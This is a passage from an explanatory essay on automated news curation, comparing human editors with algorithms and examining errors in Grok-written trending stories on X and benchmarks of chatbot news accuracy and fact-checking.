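Speed is a better argument. Some of those trends were popular for less than an hour. A curator who waits for three newsrooms to confirm a story, then takes 15 minutes to describe the trend, will often finish after readers have moved on. Apple's editors accepted this delay. Apple staff said they put accuracy before speed, and the editors published 20 stories a day while the algorithm published 51.

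An editor has to read each article only once, before it enters the pool from which MSN's software builds its pages. Personalisation makes this work look larger than it is, because the software may assemble millions of different pages from the same pool.

Human editors can also rely on a narrow range of publishers. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite an earlier study of Apple News in the United Kingdom, where editors took 75% of 1,031 Top Stories from six publishers. Apple's American algorithm took the same share from ten. Part of the difference may be due to Britain's press being more concentrated than America's, but the result still shows that employing editors doesn't guarantee variety.

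Some automated products have few known failures. Google News kept out the 4chan threads, and Bandy and Diakopoulos mention no hoaxes among the 3,144 stories that Apple's algorithm chose, although they weren't looking for any. They count the algorithm's reliance on a few large publishers as a weakness, but it may have made the list safer. Ten publishers supplied three-quarters of the section's stories, which left little room for a plagiarism mill. In one study they cite, five outlets supplied 49% of the stories Google News recommended.

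The number of known failures also depends on how closely people look for them. Washington Post journalists logged Facebook's list because they suspected a problem. Nobody seems to have done the same for Google News or Apple's Trending Stories, so their reputation is partly due to a lack of scrutiny. Google still selects Top Stories automatically, from what it calls "relevant, quality news content" on its help page about news content.

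### Editors, source lists and publishers

These cases are mainly useful for working out which safeguard would have stopped which error. They don't show that removing editors always leads to false stories, because nobody measured accuracy before and after software replaced the editors.

An approved list of publishers would certainly have stopped the 4chan threads, and a strict one would probably have stopped the Hunter obituary and MSN's mermaid stories. It also takes little work, because people judge a publisher once and software applies the decision to everything that follows. Templates worked at the Associated Press for the same reason. But the list works only if the publishers on it are reliable. Microsoft had partners and standards for them in 2023, and its homepage still carried a false report that a politician had resigned.

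A list would not have stopped MSN from attaching the wrong singer's photograph or the poll on Lilie James's death to accurate articles, and a list did not keep the old United Airlines story out of Google News in 2008. Errors of this kind need somebody who reads the finished item and can take it down. In June 2020, MSN's remaining editors could read finished items but could not reliably take them down.

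Editors most clearly outperform software at choosing what deserves attention, as Apple's two lists show and Japan's trends suggest. They are probably more accurate too, but this hasn't been measured. Their advantage in accuracy probably depends a good deal on their sources, since an editor choosing among reputable newspapers has far fewer hoaxes to catch than one choosing among social media posts. KQED reported that after the Las Vegas shooting, tweets were still naming the wrong man hours after the police had identified the killer.

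## What have AI-written trending stories got wrong?

X began testing news summaries written by Grok in early April 2024, a month before it launched them under the name Stories. The summaries replaced the old list of trends for paying users, according to Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News*. Most of the best-known errors date from the first two weeks.

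In 2021, when people still described the trends, Twitter brought in AP and Reuters to help them, according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). Three years later, X's engineering account advertised the new summaries as "curated by @grok" in an announcement reprinted in *Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature* (2024).

### Posts instead of articles

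Musk gave the fullest account of the plan in emails to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published parts of them in Big Technology's *Elon Musk's Plan For AI News*. Kantrowitz had noticed that Grok summarised a Time article without linking to it. Musk promised better citations but confirmed that Grok would not read the articles. Igor Babuschkin, who worked at xAI, described the aim as "making Grok understand the news purely from what is posted on X".

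Musk argued that a summary would update as more information came in and would draw on more posts than any editor could read. It would also put the news and the reaction to it in one place, which Ben Smith, the editor-in-chief of the news site Semafor, said was what he used to come to Twitter for. These arguments have some merit. Witnesses to an earthquake can post within seconds, and software can describe every trend, while Twitter's human editors had described only some.

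But these reasons for reading posts don't explain why articles should be ignored, and Musk gave Kantrowitz no reason for that. Others have suggested three explanations, which could all be true. Kantrowitz thought that avoiding articles might keep X clear of the copyright lawsuits that publishers were bringing against AI companies. Eight newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft that week. Danielle Coffey, who heads a trade association of news publishers, called the idea of summarising a story through other people's comments on it "a bit too cute by half". Columbia Journalism Review attributed the choice to Musk's hostility to traditional news outlets, since he often told X's users that they "are the media now". Social Media Today pointed out that Musk also wants people to stay on X instead of clicking through to other sites.

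The posts could also become less reliable over time. Social Media Today warned that publishers may post less on X if summaries there reduce their traffic. Grok would then lose some of its most reliable material.

### A missile strike that had not happened

On 4 April 2024, the day X began rolling out its redesigned Explore page, the site carried the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had not attacked, but the headline was believable because an Israeli airstrike had hit Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week and killed two generals. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones nine days after the headline appeared.

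According to Mashable's reconstruction, made while the story was trending, many accounts with blue ticks, which come with a paid Premium subscription, suddenly posted the same copied text about an Iranian attack. The jump in posts apparently turned the claim into a topic, and Grok wrote it up. France 24's *Musk’s X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) likewise blamed verified users who "started spamming" a false story. Both reports come from outside the company, so X's software may also have used other signals.

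Mashable's reporting indicates that users wrote the false claim first and Grok repeated it, although the headline said that Grok "made it up". It is unclear whether details such as "heavy" came from the posts or from the model.

Grok removed any sign of who was making the claim. A headline such as "Unverified Posts Claim Iranian Attack on Israel" would have been true and faithful to the posts. Instead, X's readers saw the attack stated as fact, in the style of a news agency. So the error came partly from how Grok wrote the headline, even if it understood every post correctly.

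Readers who clicked on the headline saw posts from the same blue-tick accounts and an unverified video of explosions. Everything on the page agreed with the headline because it all came from the same burst of posts.

The story appeared in the sidebar of X's homepage as well as in Explore. Mashable concluded that X had promoted it to "its entire user base", but Gizmodo described the summaries as a feature for paying users. Mashable's evidence for the sidebar placement is a screenshot from a broadcast by Hasan Piker, a popular streamer who may well have been a paying user. Mashable doesn't report how many people saw the story or when it came down.

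Checking almost any news site would have exposed the error, since a missile strike on Tel Aviv would have been the top story on all of them within minutes. Facebook's old rule requiring reports from three listed outlets would very probably have stopped it too. X had given up the easiest check available by excluding articles. The next day, X opened the Grok chatbot to all Premium subscribers.

### Klay Thompson's bricks

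Klay Thompson, a guard for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, missed all ten of his shots in a loss to the Sacramento Kings on 16 April 2024. A badly missed shot is a "brick" in basketball slang, so fans posted that Thompson had been throwing bricks all night. Grok produced the headline "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree", which PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* reproduces.

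Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* (2024) copied the text in case X deleted it. According to the text, Thompson was accused of vandalising several houses in Sacramento, residents had reported shattered windows, and the authorities were investigating. The story also said that the incidents had "left the community shaken", but that nobody had reported any injuries, Thompson had not commented, and the motive was unclear.

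The usual explanation, that Grok took the slang literally, may be incomplete. According to Sportskeeda (2024), several satirical basketball accounts had already begun "reporting" Thompson for vandalism because of his bricks. If Grok drew on those posts, it got the leap from missed shots to broken windows from satirists who had written it up as news. The model would then have failed to recognise parody, which is harder than interpreting common slang.

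Some of the details may also have come from the satirists, but most look like the model's work. "No injuries were reported" and "the motive remains unclear" are stock phrases from crime reports, which a language model would readily add to a story about vandalism. Two of the details were true but useless, since Thompson had said nothing about the bricks and nobody had been hurt.

Grok described the events as "bizarre" in both the headline and the summary. A human editor who wrote that word about a famous athlete would probably stop and phone someone to check the story. In Grok's story the word was just part of the style, and X evidently had no rule that held back strange accusations against named people. AP's software lacked a similar safeguard when it released the false Netflix story in 2015.

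The story was fifth on the trending list when Engadget wrote about it the day after the game. It is not known when X took it down.

By then fans had found the story and were joking that Grok was right, and some claimed that Thompson had damaged their houses too. Sportskeeda quotes a fan who insisted, "This was not Ai." These posts came after the story, so they can't have caused it. But Musk said that summaries would update as more information arrived, and a system that reads only posts can't easily tell joke claims of damage from real ones. It is unknown whether Grok ever used these posts in a later version.

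### Four types of error

The other well-known errors from that April also came from jokes. When a solar eclipse crossed North America on 8 April, users joked about where the sun had gone. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* reports that the resulting headline was "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". After an earthquake in New York, users joked that the mayor would send thousands of police into the subway to shoot the earthquake before it struck again. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) reports that this joke also became a news story.

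The table sorts the errors by type and compares them with what older products could do. A "publisher's excerpt" here is the headline and opening lines of an article, which Facebook showed after it dropped its curators' descriptions.

| Type of error | Example on X | Could a template make it? | Could a publisher's excerpt contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke read as fact | The eclipse, the police and the earthquake, Thompson's vandalism | No, because data fields have no place for a joke | Yes, if software picks an article from a satirical site |
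| Speculation read as an event | Possibly the strike on Tel Aviv | No, because the fields hold only results | Yes, as in the Megyn Kelly story |
| False claim repeated | Probably the strike on Tel Aviv; a doctored screenshot | Yes, as with the earthquake of 1925 | Yes |
| Detail invented by the product | Probably most of the details in the Thompson story | No | No, though the publisher may have invented something |

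The Tel Aviv story appears twice because the reports disagree. The Decoder thought that Grok had worked from speculation about an attack, whereas Mashable saw posts claiming that the attack had happened. Mashable's version is more convincing because its reporter looked at the posts that X displayed with the story. That leaves no clear example of speculation being mistaken for an event, although it is easy to imagine a post such as "Iran could hit Tel Aviv tonight" being misread that way.

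A template filled with the data from Thompson's game would have produced a sentence saying that he missed all ten of his shots, and could not have added a claim about a window.

Excerpts rule out only one type of error, a detail that no source ever contained. They can still repeat a source's falsehoods, as the satire and the Megyn Kelly story on Facebook's list showed. People had written those falsehoods, and the software only selected them.

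A language model adds one new kind of error to the old list, and it worsens the existing problem of mistaking jokes for news. A joke on a satirical website comes with a web address and a publisher's name, which a reader or a filter can recognise. When Grok retells the joke in its own words, it removes those clues and the tone that made the joke funny.

Some errors don't fit the table because too little is known about the posts behind them. Columbia Journalism Review mentions a story claiming that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had been ejected from the government. The story could have begun as a joke, a prediction, a lie or a misreading of election news. The summary about Kyoto that X deleted in October 2025 is equally hard to classify.

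### Chat replies are a different product

Reports about Grok's mistakes often mix errors in its trending stories with errors in its chatbot answers. The Decoder's list includes a reply to a user about "strange coincidences" in Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring, but X didn't publish that reply as news. In August 2024, five American secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, wrote to Musk about false information on ballot deadlines, which Grok had also given in answers to users.

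Since March 2025, users have been able to ask Grok questions by tagging it in a reply to any post, according to NPR (2025). This made the two products even easier to confuse, because Grok's answers now appear publicly beneath the posts they are about.

A test of the Grok chatbot reveals little about how often X's trending stories are wrong, because the two have different readers and sources. A chat reply answers a question from someone who already has doubts or wants to know more, while a trending story goes to people who haven't asked anything. Columbia Journalism Review reports that when Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked Grok about the 2025 German election, nearly all the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream news organisations. The chatbot can evidently draw on sources outside X, but by Musk's account the trending stories can't.

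Most of the evidence from recent wars is about chatbot answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers to questions about the fighting of June 2025. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, analysed more than 100,000 posts from the first three days. According to NPR's summary, the study found that drawing on Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write together, made Grok's answers more consistent, although it still contradicted itself.

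A larger war, with the United States and Israel fighting Iran, began on 28 February 2026. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reviewed Grok's replies to users who had asked about videos and images of the war. Its report, *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), found that Grok got the time and place of footage wrong, confused real material with AI-generated material, and gave different answers in different languages.

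Its later review, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), is more favourable. It covers replies that mentioned Factnameh in the year to August 2026. Some missed manipulated material, but others were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers. The replies in this sample are probably better than average, because a reply that names a fact-checking service has usually found a relevant fact-check.

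### The war and the midterms of 2026

These reviews don't cover trending stories, so we still don't know how X's news summaries handled the war. Plenty of unreliable material was circulating. PolitiFact reported that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March 2026, although there was no credible evidence that the Israeli prime minister had died. That is about 24,000 mentions a day, enough for any burst detector to pick up. The count includes posts that denied or mocked the rumour, which the detector would also have counted.

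The rumour began with a claim that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother, alongside a video of a burning house unrelated to the family. Someone reading only posts could have found a victim, a place and a video of the fire, more supporting detail than the Tel Aviv story had.

The American midterm elections that November produced a similar test. In the last week of October, posts on X alleged that four former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. The accusation was false. One video was falsely presented as a report by Channel 19, a Cleveland television station. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified its audio as AI-generated. Unger (2026) reports in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, had traced the allegations to a Russian influence network.

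The fake newscast is a particular problem for a system that reads only posts. Thousands of people may write in good faith that "Channel 19 is reporting" something, and a system that counts mentions of news outlets would treat their posts as support from a local television station. It would have to check the station's own website to find that the report didn't exist.

When Unger asked the Grok chatbot about the allegations, it called them "a fabricated narrative" from a Russian operation, so at least one Grok product could give the correct answer before the election. The chatbot also estimated that four accounts spreading the claim had received more than 3 million views, while two posts debunking it had received about 5,000. A chatbot's view counts are weak evidence, but a large gap is plausible. If so, a summary that favored popular posts would have given the lie far more weight than the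 correction.

Unger, whose article is openly hostile to Musk, accuses Grok of promoting the lies anyway. His evidence concerns users' posts that spread on X, and he does not show that Grok wrote a news story repeating the lies. Outside developers can retrieve X's news stories for 30 days, so until late November anybody with access could have checked what Grok had written about Brown. That is no longer possible unless someone saved the stories.

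### How often do the stories go wrong?

The Tel Aviv and Thompson stories prove that serious errors can reach the list, but they don't show whether Grok is wrong once in ten stories or once in ten thousand. Nobody has published how many stories Grok writes in a day or checked a representative sample of them.

The known errors are also unrepresentative. People share screenshots of stories that are funny or alarming, and readers can tell that a story about police shooting an earthquake is false. Ordinary mistakes attract much less attention. PC Gamer pointed out that if Grok had written that Thompson had just played the best game of his career, many people would have believed it. A wrong death toll or a quotation attributed to the wrong senator would be just as easy to miss. Misread jokes therefore probably make up a larger share of Grok's famous errors than of all its errors.

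The well-known errors also cluster in April 2024, when journalists were watching closely because the feature was new. The lack of famous errors since then may mean that the stories improved, or that reporters moved on to covering the chatbot. The Kyoto summary shows that mistakes had not stopped by October 2025.

The rate of false stories would not be especially hard to measure. Someone could use each day's trends as search terms to collect X's news stories for a month, pick 300 at random, and check each one against sources outside X. If all 300 were correct, the true rate of false stories would very probably be below 1%. If six were false, it would be roughly between 1% and 4%. The checker would have to save each story along with its posts, because X warns that its stories may change. Without the posts, nobody could tell whether the model had misread a joke or accurately repeated a lie.

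## Will better models make these errors disappear?

The main objection to drawing lessons from these errors is that the models have improved. X's best-known false stories, such as those about vandalism by Klay Thompson and a missile strike on Tel Aviv, date from April 2024. A current model would very probably understand the basketball slang, and if X let it search news sites, it could look for reports of the strike before writing about it.

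Recent tests support the objection. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected such claims. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, though still in most cases. Those summaries resemble trending stories more than the chatbots do, because they appear whether or not the reader wanted an AI's answer.

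Whether better models solve the problem depends on how many of the errors are misreadings and how many are faithful summaries of false posts.

### Faithful to an article

The best evidence on faithfulness is the browser audit *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, it collected summaries of political articles from 15 American outlets. In an average summary, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be verified against it. The sentences were labeled automatically, and these labels agreed with human ones on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

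| | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported by the article | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% |
| Sentences contradicted | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Sentences unverifiable | 9.9% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Summaries with every sentence supported | 25.3% | 42.1% | 12.1% |

The choice of browser mattered more than the outlet's politics or the topic, which fits the idea that better software makes fewer mistakes. But "unsupported" covers some harmless sentences. A researcher read the same 880 sentences, from 90 summaries, and found 163 that the article contradicted or could not verify:

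- 51 attributed something to the wrong person or group.
- 37 went further than the article did.
- 27 used inaccurate wording, such as "has not attempted" for "has made few attempts".
- 19 added accurate background, and another 19 drew on something else on the webpage, such as a video's title.
- 9 contained a made-up claim.
- 1 corrected a mistake in the article.

For a five-sentence summary, a rough estimate assumes that every sentence has the average error rate and that errors are independent of one another:

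- chance that all five sentences are supported = 0.828⁵ ≈ 39%
- chance that at least one is contradicted = 1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12%
- chance that at least one contains a made-up claim = 1 − 0.991⁵ ≈ 4%

The last line uses the audit's estimate that 0.9% of all sentences contain made-up claims.

The audit's own data show that the independence assumption is too simple. Summaries in the hand-checked sample averaged about ten sentences, so if errors were independent, only 0.828¹⁰, or 15%, would be fully supported. The actual figure, averaged over the three browsers, was 26.5%. Errors evidently cluster in some summaries, so more than 39% of five-sentence summaries are probably fully supported. The chance that a five-sentence summary contains at least one contradicted sentence is between 2.5% and 12.5%, regardless of how the errors cluster.

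These are good results for summaries of news articles, but attribution errors, the most common on the list, would do more harm in a summary of posts. If a browser's summary attributes a campaigner's claim to a local official, the reader still gets a claim that a journalist thought worth printing. Grok's Tel Aviv headline also dropped its attribution, which was the only sign that the claim came from unverified accounts. The audit found a related problem in summaries that were more fearful in tone than their articles, where the software had often condensed claims and weakened the hedging.

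### Two products that summarised publishers

Apple and Google have both shown readers AI-written text based on publishers' own reports, which should be the easy case. In December 2024, an iPhone notification under the BBC's name read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple's software had combined several BBC alerts into one. A few weeks later, it produced an alert that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only reached the final, which he won the next day.

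The BBC complained. Apple promised better labelling in January 2025, according to Tech.co's *Study*. That same month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It restored them later that year in iOS 26, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

Google began testing AI-written headlines in Discover, the feed of articles in its phone app, in late 2025. The Verge found one that read "Steam Machine price revealed" above an article about a games console whose maker had not revealed the price. Google called the test a small experiment, but in January 2026 it told The Verge that the headlines were now a feature and that users liked them.

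Both companies had reliable sources and the ability to build a better model. Apple's summaries came from a small model that ran on the phone, which was cheap and private, but the model was much weaker than the best ones of the time. Google had excellent models by late 2025, but fitting an article into a few words leaves little room for "not yet" or "may". A company that writes headlines for millions of readers all day has reasons to use a fast, cheap model, so improvements in the best models may take a while to reach its product. X has not disclosed which version of Grok writes its stories.

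These errors were at least easy to expose, because the BBC knew what it had published and anyone could open the article and compare it with Google's headline. A story based on thousands of posts has no single original to check it against.

### True about the world

Checking whether a claim is true requires outside evidence. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in May 2026 on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events, with web search available. The prompts included real questions from social media and adversarial ones that experts wrote to expose weaknesses.

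The benchmark measures factuality in two ways that give very different impressions. One is the share of answers with no false claims. The other is the false-claim rate, the percentage of claims in an answer that are false, averaged over all answers. If one of an answer's 20 claims is false, the answer counts as a failure on the first measure but has a false-claim rate of only 5%.

| Model | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | False-claim rate |
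|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Grok did worst per answer but better than Claude per claim, because it made more claims in each answer. X's example story about Nebius contains about six claims. If each had Grok's false-claim rate and errors were independent, about 20% of such stories would contain at least one false claim, compared with 5% at GPT-5.5's rate. These figures only show how the rates scale to a shorter text, because a chatbot with web search does a different task from a model summarising posts.

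The scores are uncertain. When experts judged the same claims independently, their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether "most states" was well enough supported. An AI judge did the final scoring and tended to reject claims that the experts accepted, although a senior fact-checker often found its rejections reasonable. The true false-claim rates are therefore probably somewhat lower. But the gap between GPT-5.5 and the others is too large for these scoring problems to explain, and it is strong evidence for the objection. With the same prompts and access to search, one model gave answers containing a false claim about a fifth as often as another.

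The largest study in which journalists did the judging is older. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to questions about the news. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant issue in 45% of them.

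Sourcing was the biggest problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as a missing link or a cited page that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, although the 45% figure is often quoted as if it were the share of answers that were false. Gemini raised the overall figure, because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems.

The share of answers with significant issues fell quickly, from 51% in an earlier round that the BBC ran alone to 37% in the BBC's part of the new study. But how well the assistants did depended heavily on the kind of question. Leaving aside sourcing, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake had happened about two months earlier, and the toll had kept changing. Assistants struggled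 most with fast-moving stories, according to the report, and those are the stories a trending module selects.

AI assistants were still misreading jokes at that point, too. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented material from a comedy segment, including a lewd pun, as news reporting. It also altered a quotation from the segment.

EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentions a hope to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event that July, still quoted the 2025 figures, so a follow-up study had probably not appeared by then. The figures describe free assistants from a year and a half ago and probably overstate how often the best current ones make errors.

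### Grok in the first hours of a war

In all of these tests, the truth was mostly available by the time the model answered. The Israel-Iran war of June 2025 better shows what happens when it isn't. DFRLab tracked what Grok told users about an AI-generated video, viewed more than 6.8 million times, that supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv.

Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a community note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. It also reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

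The note appeared at about 2:39 p.m., and Grok was citing it a minute later. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real. The answers improved within minutes, with no change to the model, because people had checked the video and written down the result where Grok could find it.

Inconsistency has a different effect in a trending story, which is written once for everybody. A chatbot with an error rate of about a third gives a bad answer to roughly one user in three, and the others may post better answers beneath it. If Grok had written a trending story about the airport that afternoon, there might have been a one-in-three chance that every reader would be told the airport was in ruins.

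Community notes usually come too late to help. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, sampled requests in January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to verify a post. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts in the final sample, only 968, or 3.3%, displayed a community note at any point, and only 55 displayed one before the first request to Grok. The median displayed note came 7.3 hours after the first request. A trending story about the same post would normally have no note to draw on.

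The study offers only indirect evidence of whether Grok's verdicts were right. In a sample of those verdicts, where Perplexity's search-based model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Wack and Warren also cite an earlier test of 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

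But readers would have had trouble checking Grok's answers. Only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

### Searching for corroboration

An obvious remedy is to have the model look for supporting evidence outside the posts before it writes. The Grok chatbot can already search the web, so X could presumably let its story-writing model do the same.

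Search works well when somebody has already checked the claim. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that reasoning and ordinary web search were not enough to make chatbots good fact-checkers. The researchers then gave the models relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, and the best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries. They concluded that the models' main limitation was "whether they have access to the right information in the first place".

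That result strongly supports giving models access to evidence, but the test was easy because the database held professional verdicts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw the same dependence on human work in its own trial, which recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The Grok chatbot's correct answer about Sherrod Brown in 2026 may also have depended on earlier human work, since NewsGuard had already traced those allegations to a Russian network.

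Full Fact's later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had more encouraging results. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots did sometimes give outdated information as current, much as Google News did with the United Airlines story in 2008.

A search can also find support that isn't independent or isn't about the right claim. In 2026 NewsGuard asked chatbots how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed, and Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites in a single network. Counting websites would have given two sources for the claim. Facebook's reviewers had the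 same weakness in 2016, when three copies of one article could have got Megyn Kelly onto the list.

Grok made a subtler error during the war. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it sometimes said the footage was real, based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate, and Iran was firing missiles at Israel, but none of them confirmed that the video was real. Sources have to confirm the specific claim being checked, and a fake is most convincing when something similar has just happened.

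Coverage is uneven, too. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on the day's news from six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were still mainly in English, and the chatbots did worse in Hindi. This affects what a model can conclude when it finds no reports of an event. If no news site mentions a missile strike on Tel Aviv, a model can be almost certain that there wasn't one, but a lack of English-language reports is only weak evidence that a small Indian town didn't flood.

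### Declining to write

A model that can't find support for a claim could decline to answer, but chatbots have been refusing less often. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Of the posts Grok answered in Wack and Warren's sample, it declined to give a verdict on 2.1%, but gave a mixed verdict on another 20%.

In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated more falsehoods after they stopped refusing to answer. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about false claims in August 2024 and none a year later, by which time they could search the web. The share of answers repeating the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard sorts every answer as a falsehood, a refusal or a debunking, so the share of debunkings must also have risen, but by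 less, from 51% to 65%.

The chatbots had become both more useful and more misleading. NewsGuard (2025) found in June of that year that the most widely repeated falsehood was about the war then under way. It claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. The 2026 test with NPR suggests that chatbots have since become much better at debunking, but it used different questions, so the results don't form a trend.

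Chatbot makers have a good reason to avoid refusals, because the user has asked for something. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. A trending module can more easily hold a story back. Nobody requested a story about the Port Ansel dam, and few readers would notice if it appeared an hour late or never.

The model could also write a more cautious story. DFRLab reviewed more than 170 of Grok's answers to users who asked whether an Iranian general was really an Israeli agent, safe in Israel, and found that Grok consistently replied that it couldn't verify the claim. So even the Grok of mid-2025 could avoid asserting an unverified claim, at least when users asked it directly whether the claim was true. A headline such as "Users Share Unverified Photo of Burst Dam" would be faithful and correct, though it would still spread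 the rumour.

Better reading can't remove the trade-off between publishing false rumours and missing real events. Suppose that 100 rumours are supported by posts that look exactly alike, and that 70 of the rumours are true. A model that reports all of them as fact publishes 30 falsehoods, while a model that reports none misses 70 real events. Because the posts don't differ, a model can't separate the true rumours from the false ones, however well it reads. It needs another source of information, or time for one to appear.

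### Which errors would remain?

None of these studies tested AI-written trending stories, whose accuracy apparently nobody has measured, so the table is an inference from related products.

| Type of error | A better model that reads only posts | A better model that also searches |
|---|---|---|
| Joke read as fact | Far fewer errors, though parody in the style of news stays difficult | Fewer still, because no reliable site has the story |
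| Speculation read as an event | Far fewer | Fewer still |
| Invented detail | Fewer, but some remain even in summaries of articles | Somewhat fewer |
| Attribution lost or wrong | Fewer, if the headline has room for it | About the same |
| False claim repeated | Little change | Far fewer once somebody has checked the claim, but little change in the first minutes |

Most of the famous errors of April 2024 belong in the first row, so a better model would make the feature look much more reliable. The last row matters most in an emergency. A strong model might still detect some false claims from the posts alone, for instance when many accounts have pasted the same text or witnesses contradict one another. But both signs are weak when thousands of people are sincerely repeating what they have just read.

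In Port Ansel, somebody posts the photograph at 7:55. By 8:00, a model that reads only posts has the photograph, its caption and messages from many frightened people. A model with good search tools could do better than that, and better than Grok in 2024 or many human readers. It could confirm the earthquake from the seismological agency's data, and an image search might find the photograph in an old report from the country where the dam actually burst.

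If the picture were new and AI-generated, there would be no old report to find. The local paper might not have published anything by eight o'clock, and the dam's operator would still be inspecting the dam. Even an excellent model could not determine at that point whether the dam had burst, and the story would be safe only if X's rules delayed it.

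## What protects readers once a false story is published?

Suppose X publishes "Dam Bursts Above Port Ansel After Morning Earthquake" at 8:00, and several thousand people read it before the operator reports that the dam is intact. The notice that Grok can make mistakes might have made some of them cautious, and a correction might reach some of them later. If X had reason to fear lawsuits over false stories, it might also have waited to publish this one.

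### Labels and trust

Research on how readers react to automated news began with templated stories. In *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2018) had 986 people rate two articles each, one about sport and one about finance. Software wrote some of the articles and people wrote the others. The researchers separated the effect of the text from the effect of the stated author by varying the two independently, so some readers saw a computer's article credited to a person, or the reverse.

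Readers gave slightly better ratings to articles labelled as human work, whoever had written them. But the text itself affected ratings more than the label did, and in Graefe's results the computer-written articles scored higher for credibility and journalistic expertise, and lower for readability. Haim and Graefe, in *Automated News*, found only small differences when each person read a single article. People who read two side by side preferred the human-written one for readability and the automated one for credibility.

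Templated stories are full of exact figures, which may be why readers found them credible. If so, readers would probably have believed AP's false report on Netflix's earnings too, since it was just as precise as the correct reports.

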